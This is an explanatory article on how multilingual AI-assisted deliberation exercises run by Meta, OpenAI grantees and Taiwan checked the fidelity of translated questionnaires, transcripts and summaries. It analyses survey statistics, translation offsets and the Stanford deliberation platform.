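# How multilingual AI-assisted deliberation exercises checked the fidelity of their translations and summaries

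## The exercises, and where translation and summarization enter

A public deliberation exercise recruits ordinary people, gives them information on a disputed question, has them discuss it and records what they think. Since 2022 Meta, OpenAI and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs have run or paid for such exercises on the rules that AI systems and online platforms should follow. Participants spoke Hindi, Portuguese, Turkish and Tagalog, among other languages, but Meta's partners and OpenAI reported the results in English. Depending on the exercise, people or software translated the questions, transcribed the talk, and grouped or summarized the comments, and each of these steps can distort what a participant meant.

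### Three programmes

In November 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced its Community Forums, which *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) described as a new way of making decisions on hard questions. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, was to host a forum that December in consultation with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab supplied the method, Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of people answers a questionnaire, reads balanced materials, holds small-group discussions, questions experts and answers the questionnaire again. Meta receives the survey answers and key themes from the discussions, and its teams use both in product and policy decisions. Meta says the forum on bullying in the metaverse (its shared virtual-reality spaces) played a direct role in the addition of mute assist,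 a speech-detection tool for creators.

Taiwan's programme began in May 2023, when its Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the Alignment Assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organization. According to the ministry's *Alignment Assemblies*, the goal was a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI. The ministry expected to pass what it learned to policymakers and technology developers, at a time when Taiwan's cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI. Taiwan has also held consultations on Polis, an open-source tool that lets people write short statements and vote on one another's, then groups the participants by their votes.

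OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically how AI systems should behave. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish its findings by October 20, 2023. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least for the time being, but it planned to learn from them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) announced a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into the company's models. Nearly all the grant projects used AI within the process itself, for instance to provide a chat interface, turn speech into text or synthesize data.

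Sources number Meta's forums inconsistently. Meta, in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), counts a pilot on climate misinformation and then a "first full" forum on the metaverse. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, call the forum of October 2023 the second, while Democracy Technologies, a news site, calls it Meta's third. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* calls the forum of October 2024 the "third Meta Community Forum" in its text and the second on generative AI in its headline. It is safer to identify the forums by month and year, adding the subject for November 2025, when two forums took place in the same two countries.

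| Exercise | Date | Countries | Languages of participation | Software used on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: climate misinformation (pilot) | 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | Not given | Not given |
| Meta: bullying in the metaverse | December 2022 | 32 countries | 23 or 19 (accounts differ) | Stanford Online Deliberation Platform |
| Meta: AI chatbots | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | Portuguese, German, Spanish, English | Stanford platform |
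| Meta: AI agents | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | English, Hindi, Turkish, Arabic | Stanford platform |
| Industry-Wide Forum: AI agents | November 2025 | India, United States | Not given | Stanford platform |
| Meta: AI wearables | November 2025 | India, United States | Hindi, English | Stanford platform |
| Taiwan: alignment assemblies | From 2023 | Taiwan | Not given | Not given |
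| Taiwan: Polis consultations | See the section on Polis | Taiwan | See the section on Polis | Polis |
| OpenAI: ten grant projects | 2023 | Differ by project | Differ by project; include Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon | Differs by project; includes chat interfaces, speech recognition and data synthesis |

"Not given" means that the detail is missing from the organizer's overview page, though a fuller report may include it. These pages are Meta's list of forums for the pilot, the ministry's page for Taiwan, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* for the Industry-Wide Forum, which Stanford led with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies.

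Some entries are firmer than others. For December 2022, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives 23 languages, whereas Ovadya's *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It’s Turning to AI* gives 19. The difference matters because each language adds a version of the questionnaire that someone should check.

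This is clearer for the later forums. In October 2023 the four national samples deliberated separately, each in its own language, and Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes the same arrangement for the five countries in the October 2024 forum. The Stanford platform runs the small-group video calls. It manages the speaker queue, prompts quiet participants, intervenes when someone is uncivil and helps each group frame its questions for the experts.

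### Six steps from a comment to a report

Fidelity is how far a transcript, translation or summary keeps what a participant said, including its direction (for or against), its strength and its conditions. For example, a participant might tell her group, "Chatbots may joke about religion, but only if I ask." She is in favour, but she goes no further than permitting the jokes, and she sets a condition. Her words pass through up to six steps before they reach a reader of the final report, and an error could plausibly occur at each.

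1. The translated question. Someone wrote the question in English: should chatbots be allowed to joke about religion? If the translator picks a verb closer to "mock", she may well answer no, and the direction of her answer has changed before she has said a word.

2. The discussion. In a room with a single language nobody needs a translation. Where captions carry her words to speakers of other languages, "if I ask" can arrive as "if asked", and her neighbours start to debate a chatbot that jokes in a group chat whenever anybody there requests it.

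3. The transcript. She lowers her voice towards the end, and the speech recognition software stops at "religion". The condition is gone. What remains is a perfectly good sentence.

4. The translated statement. Her language has one verb for permission and another for likelihood, while the English "may" covers both. A translation with "might" turns her permission into a forecast.

5. The summary. A language model condenses forty comments into "participants were comfortable with religious humour". Her grudging permission now counts as comfort, and again the condition is missing.

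6. The English report. An author who needs a quotation for a passage on lifting restrictions uses her sentence there. Every word of it is correct, yet she was asking for a restriction.

A small change in wording can greatly change the meaning. Her sentence has ten words, so a transcript that omits "but" has a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken) of 10%. A transcript that adds "not" after "may" has the same rate, although the missing "but" does no harm and the added "not" reverses her view.

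Conditions deserve particular attention because they can reverse a result. In the October 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues found that 24.7% of German participants favoured chatbots using past conversations even if the user is not informed, while 74.4% favoured it if the user is informed. A summary that left out whether the user is informed could report either a small minority or a clear majority in favour.

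Few comments go through all six steps. A rating on a scale from 0 to 10 needs no transcript and no summary of its wording, so its fidelity depends almost entirely on the translated question and the background material that came with it. For the wearables forum of November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 85.2% of Indian participants used a chatbot that answered questions from the briefing materials. Most of them therefore received a model's wording as well as the text that an advisory committee had vetted. A statement typed into Polis needs no transcript, but other people may vote on a translation of it. A recorded focus group whose organizers publish in English can need every step except a translated discussion.

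The wearables forum shows why the last step belongs on the list. Stanford published one report on the Indian participants, who deliberated in Hindi, and another on the Americans, who deliberated in English. Four quotations from the discussions appear word for word in both reports, including the hope that the glasses could "turn itself on in an emergency situation to record things". The American report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) presents that remark as a view of the American participants. Perhaps both reports came from one joint draft. Either way, a reader cannot tell whether the English words are a translation from Hindi or what an American said.

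Numbers can also be misreported at this stage, even without translation. The text of the Indian report gives support for always-on glasses after deliberation as 29.4%, but its table gives 39.4%, which matches the reported drop of 13.1 points from 52.5%.

### Safeguards, and four situations

A safeguard is any part of a process meant to protect fidelity, whether or not anyone measured its effect. Examples include asking a bilingual colleague to read a translation and asking participants to approve the statement a model wrote for them. A measured check is a safeguard that yields a reported number, such as an error rate or the share of a summary's claims that someone could find in the source. The distinction matters because using a sensible safeguard is not evidence that it worked.

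At any given step, an exercise is in one of four situations:

- The organizers avoided translation by design, for example by giving each language its own discussion rooms.
- People reviewed the translation, transcript or summary, but published no figure for how good it was.
- Somebody measured its fidelity and reported the result.
- The documents do not say what happened.

These labels apply to steps, and one exercise can have several. The October 2023 forum avoided translation in its discussions, but it still had to translate the questionnaire that put its 38 proposals to people in four languages. Even when each language has a separate room, a Portuguese remark has to be translated before it can be quoted in English.

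Missing documentation has to be a separate category, because a report's omission of a step is only weak evidence that nobody took it. A polling firm may have an in-house procedure for translating questionnaires that the client's report doesn't mention, and a research team may have listened to its recordings again without thinking this worth reporting. Still, without documentation, an outsider has no grounds for confidence in the translation.

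The terms of OpenAI's grants help explain why measured checks might be rare. The company listed eight factors for reviewing applications, from robustness against trolls to legibility, and encouraged teams to set metrics for the quality of their methods. Its example metrics were participant satisfaction, shifts in polarization and scalability. They did not include the accuracy of translations or summaries, though teams could invent their own metrics. OpenAI also encouraged teams to document their processes in a structured form, as "process cards" and "run reports", where later readers can look for evidence of such checks.

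### Checking a translation

Back-translation means having a translated text independently translated back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. For example, one person translates an English question into Hindi, a second person who has not seen the English translates the Hindi back, and a third compares the two English texts. If "only if the user is informed" is missing from the version that comes back, one of the translations dropped it. The method is attractive because the people running the survey can spot such errors without reading Hindi.

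Back-translation can also miss a bad translation. One proposal in the October 2023 questionnaire concerned "unpredictable and edgy" responses from chatbots. In English, "edgy" can mean daring or nervous. If a translator chooses a word that means only nervous, the back-translator may correctly write "edgy". The two English texts then match because the English word is ambiguous, and respondents rate nervous chatbots. Independence also matters because software that translates in both directions may make an error on the way out and undo it on the way back.

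Team review starts from the target language. Two or more translators draft their versions separately, then compare them with someone who knows what each question is supposed to measure. They discuss the differences, one person settles any remaining disagreements, and ideally they test the result on a few native speakers before the survey starts. With "edgy", two translators would quite likely have picked different words, and the team would have found the problem by comparing them. Team review requires several skilled people for each language, and the survey's owner has to trust their judgement.

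Both methods suit a questionnaire because its text is fixed before anyone answers it, though checking it can still take a lot of work. The metaverse forum's 56 proposals came to 1,288 sentences across 23 languages, not counting the pros and cons or the briefing materials. Discussion is harder to check because nobody knows beforehand what participants will say, and the volume soon exceeds what a team can review line by line. A check on translated comments therefore usually has to use a sample or rely on software.

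Checking the fidelity of a machine translation, which software produces without a human translator, requires comparing the output with its source. Anyone who reads English can judge the output's fluency without the source, and machine translations now read so well that it is tempting to skip the comparison. Clumsy wording at least gives readers a reason to suspect an error. They have no such reason with "Chatbots may joke about religion", which is short, grammatical and entirely believable as something a participant might have said.

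## Translated questionnaires in Meta's Community Forums

The questionnaire matters more than any other text in Meta's forums because most of the published findings are averages and percentages of participants' answers to it. If the Portuguese version of a question differs slightly in meaning from the German one, the comparison between Brazil and Germany will be flawed, however careful the work in the discussion rooms.

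### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

For the December 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, 14 survey firms recruited people in 32 countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that more than 6,300 people deliberated, while Meta reports 6,488. Participants rated 56 proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after a weekend of discussion, and a control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. Support for giving platform owners access to video capture in members-only spaces, for example, rose from 59% to 71%.

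Stanford counts 23 languages, but *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 19, as does *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the survey data from both forums. One side may, for example, have counted Brazilian and European Portuguese separately, but none of these sources explains the difference. *Beyond Polarization* also counts 71 opinion questions, 15 more than there were proposals, so the translators had more than the proposals to translate.

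The October 2023 forum on AI chatbots was much smaller. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It invited some of the interested people to deliberate and kept others as controls. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. The source questionnaire was in English, so it needed only three translations.

### What the documents record about translation

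Chang and colleagues explain the recruitment and weighting of the 2023 samples in detail, including the procedure that matched each sample to its country's mix of age, gender and education. They do not name the questionnaire's translators or describe a back-translation, a review by a second translator or a pretest with native speakers. The report's page on limitations is about the arguments behind people's opinions, which Chang and colleagues left for later reports. YouGov may have followed an in-house procedure that the report leaves out.

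The translation process for 2022 is less clear. According to Stanford's announcement, the survey firms selected the participants and an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. The announcement doesn't mention a translator for either these materials or the questionnaire. The results are in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Metaverse Community Forum*. For the design and weighting, the announcement refers readers to a separate methodology report, which is also the most likely place for any written translation procedure.

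The Behavioral Insights Team created the 2023 briefing materials, which explained how chatbots work and what each recommendation might look like in practice. The team doesn't mention in its account who translated them into Portuguese, German and Spanish. The materials also matter for the survey, since participants read them between their first and second answers.

Each country's questionnaire had its own education categories, which Chang and colleagues later merged into four, so somebody adapted the text to local conditions as well as translating it. The German version recorded only school tracks, so the report has no figures for Germans with higher education. Its English explanation of those tracks swaps two of them, equating *Realschule* with about ninth grade and *Hauptschule* with about tenth. The error doesn't affect any results, but it suggests that nobody who knew German schools read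 the English text closely.

The English wording of the proposals also varies within the report. In one table, participants approve of "peer-reviewed scientific information, or discussions in major press outlets" as a source. In another, the proposal is that chatbots should cite *only* such material, which is a much stronger demand. One table also omits the word "primarily" from the proposal on national organizations. Anyone checking the German questionnaire would first have to establish which English text the translators used.

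The 2023 results report does not quote participants. The Behavioral Insights Team quotes some in its own analysis of a sample of the discussions, including one from Spain and one from Brazil, whose words appear in English with no translator named. Asked to consider which sources a chatbot should use, the Spanish participant oddly says that "it would be able to take into account" mainly international organizations. The Spanish verb may have been *podría*, which can mean "would be able to" but is also commonly used to make suggestions. If so, the translation turned a suggestion into a statement about what the software can do.

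Survey answers can serve as a rough check on such qualitative accounts. The Behavioral Insights Team writes that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships between people and chatbots, but the survey answers don't support singling out these two countries. After deliberation, 47.4% of Spaniards and 45.7% of Brazilians opposed allowing such relationships if users are informed, compared with 50.5% of Germans.

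### Why before-and-after comparisons can survive a poor translation

A translation offset is a shift in the answers to a survey question caused by the wording of one language version. For example, if a proposal sounds slightly friendlier in German than in English, Germans might rate it half a point higher than they would have rated a faithful version. If a person's true opinion is θ before the deliberation and θ′ after it, and the offset is *b*, their answers are θ + *b* on the first questionnaire and θ′ + *b* on the second. Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels the offset and leaves θ′ − θ.

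The forums also use a difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in a control group that did not deliberate from the change among participants. This is meant to remove changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a news story or by answering the same questions twice. Controls in Germany answered in German, so the translation offset cancels out of their change too.

The proposal that chatbots should take their information primarily from the user's national organizations illustrates this. The mean for German participants rose by 0.48, from 5.32 to 5.80, while the mean for German controls fell by 0.53, from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference-in-differences is therefore 1.01, the largest that Chang and colleagues found in Germany. The table below compares the published means with what the true means would be if the German wording had raised or lowered every answer by a hypothetical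 half point.

| Support for national organizations as the main source | As published | True values if the German wording added 0.5 | True values if the German wording took away 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German participants, before and after | 5.32, 5.80 | 4.82, 5.30 | 5.82, 6.30 |
| German controls, before and after | 6.02, 5.49 | 5.52, 4.99 | 6.52, 5.99 |
| Difference-in-differences | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
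| Gap to Brazilian participants (6.99) before deliberation | 1.67 | 2.17 | 1.17 |

The effect of deliberating is the same in every column, but the gap between Germany and Brazil is nearly twice as large in the second-to-last column as in the last. The ranking of countries is also sensitive to wording. After deliberation, the Germans were the least supportive of the four groups. But if the German wording lowered their score by half a point, their true figure is 6.30, practically level with Spain's 6.27 and the United States' 6.35.

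A result that translation offsets do not affect can still be doubtful for other reasons. More than half of the 1.01 comes from the fall among the German controls, who had started 0.70 above the participants. Germany was the only country where the two groups differed widely at the start, with significant differences on 13 of 36 proposals. About 40% of the invited Germans turned up, whereas 81% of the controls completed the second survey, so the people who deliberated were more self-selected. A difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between two groups, but it assumes that both would have moved in parallel without the forum, and nobody can verify that here.

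### Where the protection fails

The cancellation works for average ratings but not, in general, for percentages, which are what most readers remember. Suppose someone moves from 5, the midpoint, to 6 and so joins those in favour. If a friendlier translation adds one point to both answers, the questionnaire records a move from 6 to 7 and counts this person as in favour both times. The same change of mind then raises support in one language and not in another. The two measures were only loosely connected in the 2022 results. Support for platform access to video rose by 12 percentage points while its average rose by 0.44. Support for acting against creators whose spaces see repeated bullying rose by only about 10 percentage points, although its average rose by more, 0.51.

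A translation may stretch the scale as well as shift it. If the German version of a question uses stronger language, supporters may go higher and opponents lower, making the recorded answer *a*θ + *b* with *a* greater than 1. Subtraction removes *b* but leaves *a*. With *a* = 1.2, the German effect of 1.01 would correspond to a true effect of about 0.84. The direction of the effect is still right, but its size is no longer comparable with the same figure from Spain. Also, if favorable wording in the translation has already raised a participant's answer to 10, it cannot show any further increase. Brazilian participants began at an average of 8.09 on letting chatbots use people's online activity with their permission, which leaves little room for an increase.

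Translation problems are most awkward when discussion clarifies the wording. For example, the German phrase for "national organizations" could have had an unpleasant nationalist ring that lowered the proposal's score by half a point in the first survey. After reading the briefing and talking for a weekend, participants would have learned that the phrase meant bodies such as a health ministry, and their second answers would no longer be affected. The control group, which had no briefing or discussion, would still have scored the proposal half a point lower. The analysis would then count half a point of the 1.01 as a change of opinion, although it came from clearing up a bad translation. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened, but the calculation could not detect it.

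In the 2023 data, the United States, where people answered in the original English, had 4 statistically significant differences-in-differences, compared with 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. More movement in the translated versions would be expected if discussion were clearing up translation problems. With only four countries, this is weak evidence, since Spaniards may simply have been readier to change their minds.

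The "don't know" answers suggest that translation was not the main source of confusion. On the proposal that chatbots for amusement should prefer "unpredictable and edgy" responses, 19.2% of Germans initially chose "don't know", as did 18.1% of Americans. On whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse other questions, the American share was the highest of the four countries, at 23.5%. The English itself was hard to understand. These shares fell nearly everywhere after deliberation, so discussion did clarify something. The drop also means that the average rating after deliberation may include people who gave no rating before it. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by including only people who gave a rating both times.

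### Comparing levels between countries

Chang and colleagues advise readers to treat the 2023 forum as four independent deliberations because YouGov recruited each national sample separately. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) repeats the advice for the five countries of the October 2024 forum, where nearly 900 people deliberated and 1,033 served as controls. Translation offsets matter little to readers who follow this advice, but the 2023 report doesn't always follow it. The report ranks the countries on many proposals and highlights, for example, a gap of almost 22 points between Brazil and the United States on letting users interact with chatbots in any way the law allows.

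Brazil's results show why such rankings need care. Before deliberation, Brazilian participants gave the highest average of the four countries on 24 of the 34 proposals with ordinary ratings (a count from the report's tables). They were the most favourable to chatbots relying *primarily* on national organizations and, narrowly, to chatbots relying *primarily* on global authorities such as the World Health Organization, though it is hard to want both. Survey researchers call this pattern acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and its strength differs between populations. Like a translation offset, it raises average ratings but largely cancels out when ratings from before and after deliberation are compared.

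A crude correction is to subtract the difference between the countries' averages over all 34 proposals, which is 0.69 (6.48 for Brazil and 5.79 for Germany). This reduces the gap on national organizations from 1.67 to 0.98. The correction assumes that opinions in the two countries are equally favorable on average across the questionnaire, which may be wrong, as Brazilians could really be more relaxed about chatbots. Still, some of the remaining gap is probably genuine, because the Behavioral Insights Team, working from the discussions, also found Brazil to be an outlier in insisting on local perspectives.

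One proposal may have had a translation problem. It asks whether chatbots should present the tradeoffs on a topic from the country "in which they were created". Brazilian participants rated this at 7.70, while averages in the other three countries ranged from 5.14 to 6.01. The Brazilian control group also gave the highest rating of the four control groups, though by a smaller margin (7.22, against 5.49 to 6.22), so chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The high rating is puzzling because most well-known chatbots come from the United States, and these same Brazilians favoured local perspectives. In English, "they" could refer to the chatbots or, less naturally, to the tradeoffs or perspectives. A Portuguese translator has to choose, because the word for "created" takes the gender of whatever was created. If the Portuguese version asked about perspectives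 created in a country, Brazilians may have rated a quite different proposal. A Spanish translator faces the same choice, but the Spanish average was low, at 5.35, so for this explanation to hold, the two translators must have chosen differently. This is a guess that could easily be checked against the Portuguese questionnaire.

### A strange number that translation did not cause

Some oddities in the data look like translation errors but have another origin. In the tables of ratings from 0 (strong opposition) to 10, the statement that a chatbot should inform users that they are interacting with a bot averages between 2.2 and 2.5 in all four countries. These averages seem to show firm opposition, but elsewhere in the report hardly anyone opposes the idea. Before deliberation, only 5.5% of Americans thought it unnecessary to inform users.

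The English version shows whether translation could have caused this figure, because a translation error could distort the Portuguese, German or Spanish answers but not those of Americans, who read the original. The American average is 2.18, the lowest of the four, which rules translation out. The oddity is also almost the same size everywhere, and independent translators would have had to make the same mistake three times to produce that.

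The actual question offered a list of options. Participants could choose to have the chatbot inform users with every response (33.6% of Americans), periodically (27.2%), at first registration (30.4%) or not at all (5.5%), and 3.3% did not know. Number these answers from 1 to 5 and take the average:

0.336 × 1 + 0.272 × 2 + 0.304 × 3 + 0.055 × 4 + 0.033 × 5 = 2.18

The same calculation gives 2.46 for Brazil and 2.42 for both Germany and Spain, matching the published figures. Chang and colleagues describe the number as an average rating on the 0-to-10 scale, and the explanation here is an inference from their percentages. But four matches to two decimal places leave little doubt that someone averaged the option codes instead.

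This error reverses a finding. The report lists significant differences-in-differences of 0.20 for the United States and 0.19 for Spain on this statement. These look like growing support for telling users, but a higher code means fewer notices. The share of American participants who wanted a notice with every response fell from 33.6% to 19%. Counting "don't know" as 5 distorts the figure further, because a Spanish participant who switches from "don't know" to any other answer lowers the average. Without the "don't know" answers, the Spanish participants' average rises by about 0.20 instead of the published 0.09. A perfect translation would not have prevented these problems, and checking only the questionnaire would not have caught them.

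### Testing whether versions are equivalent

The main statistical method for checking whether survey questions work the same way in two languages fits the notation above. It needs several questions about the same underlying attitude. For each question in each language, the analyst estimates how strongly the answers vary with that attitude (the *a*) and where they start from (the *b*). If the questions group together in the same way in both languages, the versions have configural invariance. If the *a* values also match, they have metric invariance, and researchers can compare changes and correlations across languages. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, in which the *b* values match too. Scalar invariance often fails in surveys of many countries, and researchers may then rely on the subset of questions that pass.

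The method can only detect a question that works differently from the others in its group. If every question in the group is half a point friendlier in German, the model attributes the half point to the German respondents rather than to the translation.

A related method tests for differential item functioning, in which people with the same overall score have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. Results from the five knowledge questions in the 2023 forum show a pattern that might prompt such a test. Before deliberation, Americans did better than people in the other countries at recognizing a use of chatbots (69.1% correct, against 39.8% in Brazil) and naming their challenges (51.2% against 23.1%). But they did worst at defining how chatbots work, with 29.5% correct, while the other countries scored between 38.2% and 43.9%. Perhaps the correct answer was obscure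 in English and the translators made it clearer. National percentages aren't enough for the test, which requires each person's answers so that the analyst can compare Americans and Brazilians who did equally well on the other questions.

Chang and colleagues report no test of either kind. YouGov conducted around 4,000 baseline interviews per country, which would be ample for such a test if they included the proposals. The questionnaire also has suitable groups of questions, including three on whether chatbots may touch on topics that people find offensive.

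Researchers can measure an offset more directly by randomly assigning each person in a bilingual group to one language version. Any difference in the averages beyond chance then comes from the version. But bilingual people may understand a clumsy translation better than other speakers do, and answering in a different language can itself bring different attitudes to mind. A cheaper method that needs no statistics is to interview a few native speakers before the survey and ask them to explain each question in their own words. This would have been a good way to learn what Brazilians took "they" to mean.

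When no one has tested the translated versions of a questionnaire, analysts can choose measures that depend less on the translation. Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which is based on whether, in each pair of people, the one who gave the higher rating in the first survey also did so in the second. It equals 1 when the whole order stays the same. Within one language version, a translation error that shifts every rating by the same amount or stretches the scale does not change the order, as long as answers stay clear of the ends of the scale. If several languages are ranked together, constant shifts would keep the language groups apart in both surveys and make the order look more stable than it is, but this would affect controls as much as participants. The participants' order changed more than the controls' on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. This is good evidence that deliberation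 changed minds in a way that a constant translation error could not produce. However, τ does not show which way opinion moved, which matters because Meta had asked people whether they favoured its proposals.

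## Same-language discussion rooms and their transcripts on Stanford's platform

Between the two questionnaires, participants in Meta's forums discuss the proposals in video calls on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Everyone in a call speaks the same language, so participants don't need translation to understand each other. Language differences become a problem when participants send questions to a panel of experts, and when someone analyses discussions held in several languages. Software transcribes each discussion live, and the platform acts on the transcripts while people are still speaking.

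### How a session runs

More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and the end of 2025, including participants in a Taiwanese assembly in March 2024. According to Gelauff and colleagues, who developed it, an organizer prepares an agenda in one language and sets up a group of identical rooms for it. All rooms in a group share the same agenda, language and starting time, so a forum in four languages needs at least four groups.

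As people arrive, the software picks them at random and fills one room after another, usually with 8 to 15 people. Latecomers can end up together in the last rooms. In October 2023 the average room held about ten people, calculated by dividing the hours participants spent in rooms by the rooms' scheduled hours.

After instructions and introductions, the room takes up the proposals one at a time. The screen shows vetted arguments for and against the current proposal. Microphones stay off until someone clicks a button to speak. Each speaker gets 45 seconds, and anyone else who clicks joins a queue visible to the whole room. A listener may also interrupt for 15 seconds, which people use to report sound problems or ask for an urgent clarification, so someone who mishears a remark can check it with the speaker immediately.

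No moderator leads the discussion, and the software offers no summaries. Moderators at Stanford's in-person events similarly have instructions not to rephrase what participants say. This is a safeguard because a moderator's paraphrase, like a translation, can omit a condition that the speaker stated.

The software encourages people to speak. It prompts the whole room after 20 seconds of silence, and an individual after a period without contributing, typically three minutes. It picks the wording of each prompt at random from up to 20 versions in each language, some of which include the argument that the group has discussed least. The room moves to the next proposal when a poll shows that at least two people, and more than half of those who answer, are ready. Otherwise the software moves the room on at 120% of the allotted time, or at 100% for the last proposal.

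Participants did not see these prompts from February 2025 to February 2026, although the logs recorded them as shown. Both November 2025 forums fall in that period, so a researcher who relied on the logs would be studying the effect of messages that nobody received.

Groups usually spend the last 15 minutes on questions for the experts. Each participant types one question, and the group ranks them all. The software combines the rankings with a Borda score, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Starting with the top question, participants suggest improvements, and the question's author makes the edits. The group then ranks the questions twice more, choosing one each time so that it can avoid picking near-duplicates.

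The author thus controls the wording until the question leaves the room, except that since November 2023 the software has submitted unfinished questions when time runs out, if they are long enough. Someone typing "Can an agent spend my money if I haven't approved it?" might only get as far as "money", and the group would then rank a different question. The author can correct it during editing if the group reaches that stage. The minimum length depends on the language, and the developers adjusted it for some languages in February 2026.

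Gelauff and colleagues cite two randomized trials of the platform. In Finland, organizers assigned participants to an in-person discussion with a moderator, a video call with a moderator, or the platform without one, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. An audio-only trial in Nepal had mostly similar results. The trials support the claim that people can deliberate on the platform in languages other than English, but they compared changes of opinion, not the accuracy of transcripts.

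### What the rooms avoid and what they give up

In October 2023, Brazilian participants talked with one another in Portuguese, so they did not need captions to make themselves understood to, for example, a German speaker. If a participant attached a condition to her support, the others in her room heard it directly, including her tone of voice, and she could correct anyone who missed it.

Nobody has published a figure for how many misunderstandings same-language rooms prevent, so they are a safeguard, not a measured check. Measuring their effect would require mixed-language rooms for comparison. There is still good reason to trust them, because they remove the need for a translation and so don't depend on anyone's skill in reviewing one.

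Because each room uses one language, Brazilians don't hear Germans' arguments directly. A consideration that is common in Germany and rare in Brazil reaches Brazilians only through the briefing materials, the arguments on the screen or the expert session. This is a loss for a company that wants rules for a product used in both countries. The forum can show that Germans and Brazilians disagree after thinking about a proposal separately, but not whether they would still disagree after talking to each other.

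Someone also has to choose the languages for separate rooms. The October 2024 forum used only English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic for its five countries, so Nigerians and South Africans presumably deliberated in English. Gelauff and colleagues list only English and Hindi for the industry-wide forum of November 2025, which had 503 participants from India and the United States.

Many Indians speak no Hindi, and for many Nigerians and South Africans English is a second language. A sample can match a country's mix of age, gender and education and still leave out people who speak only Tamil or only Zulu. Those who take part in a second language have to translate their own thoughts, and may express a simpler opinion than the one they hold. No check on transcripts would find this, because the transcript matches exactly what the person said. The announcements of the two forums do not explain how the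 organizers chose the languages or what happened to people who spoke others.

The platform itself would allow more languages. A Finnish deliberation in November 2023 took place in both Finnish and Swedish, and the metaverse forum used many more. But each additional language requires its own agenda and enough speakers attending at the same time to fill a room.

### Questions and answers across languages

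In October 2023, the rooms in all four languages sent their questions to one international panel of experts (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025, *Question the Questions*). Someone had to translate the questions into the panel's language and the answers back. Live interpreters could do this, but under time pressure they may drop a qualification. Translated subtitles would be cheaper, but they add speech recognition errors to translation errors. Local experts in each country could answer without translation, but participants in different countries would then hear different answers.

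De and colleagues do not say which method the organizers used or who translated the questions. The platform has offered optional subtitles since April 2020, but Gelauff and colleagues do not describe them as translated. The plenary also takes place outside the platform. The November 2025 forum may have used local experts. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the people who vetted its briefing materials included academics from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur, both in India, and some of the vetters also sat on the expert panels. The lab doesn't say what language the panelists answered in.

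An interpreting error in the plenary could bias the results more than a translation offset in the questionnaire. The error would not cancel out, because the plenary comes between the two surveys and the control group doesn't attend it. Suppose an expert says that a chatbot stores conversations only if the user agrees, and the Spanish interpreter leaves out the condition. Spanish participants may become warier of chatbots while Spanish controls will not, so the effect of the interpreter's mistake will appear in the difference-in-differences estimate as an effect of deliberation.

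Meaning can also be lost when questions are selected, since a panel has time for only about ten. De and colleagues compared the questions moderators chose in 12 sessions, including two each from the October 2023 and October 2024 forums, with those chosen by software. (They list Brazil in place of Turkey for 2024, apparently by mistake.) Their standard is justified representation, a concept from voting theory. If people propose *n* questions and the panel can take *k*, any group of *n*/*k* people with a shared concern deserves one question. In the first session of 2023, with 293 questions and 11 places, that is about 27 people.

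To apply the standard, De and colleagues needed to measure how well a question serves a person who did not write it. They had a language model convert each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and used the similarity between two lists as the similarity between the questions. The closer a panel question is to the one a person proposed, the better it serves her. A group has a valid complaint if some question the panel didn't receive is closer to every member's question than any of the panel's questions is to any member's.

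The published score is the size of the largest group with such a complaint, divided by *n*/*k*. Multiplying the score by *n*/*k* gives the approximate number of people in that group, counting each proposed question as one person.

| Session | Questions proposed and asked | Group that deserves a question | Largest group left out: moderators' choice | Random choice | Average list by GPT-4o | Best possible choice of participants' questions |
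|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023, first | 293, 11 | 26.6 | 60 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| October 2023, second | 272, 9 | 30.2 | 25 | 36 | 32 | 8 |
| October 2024, first | 164, 8 | 20.5 | 26 | 25 | 19 | 5 |
| October 2024, second | 175, 10 | 17.5 | 14 | 22 | 14 | 5 |

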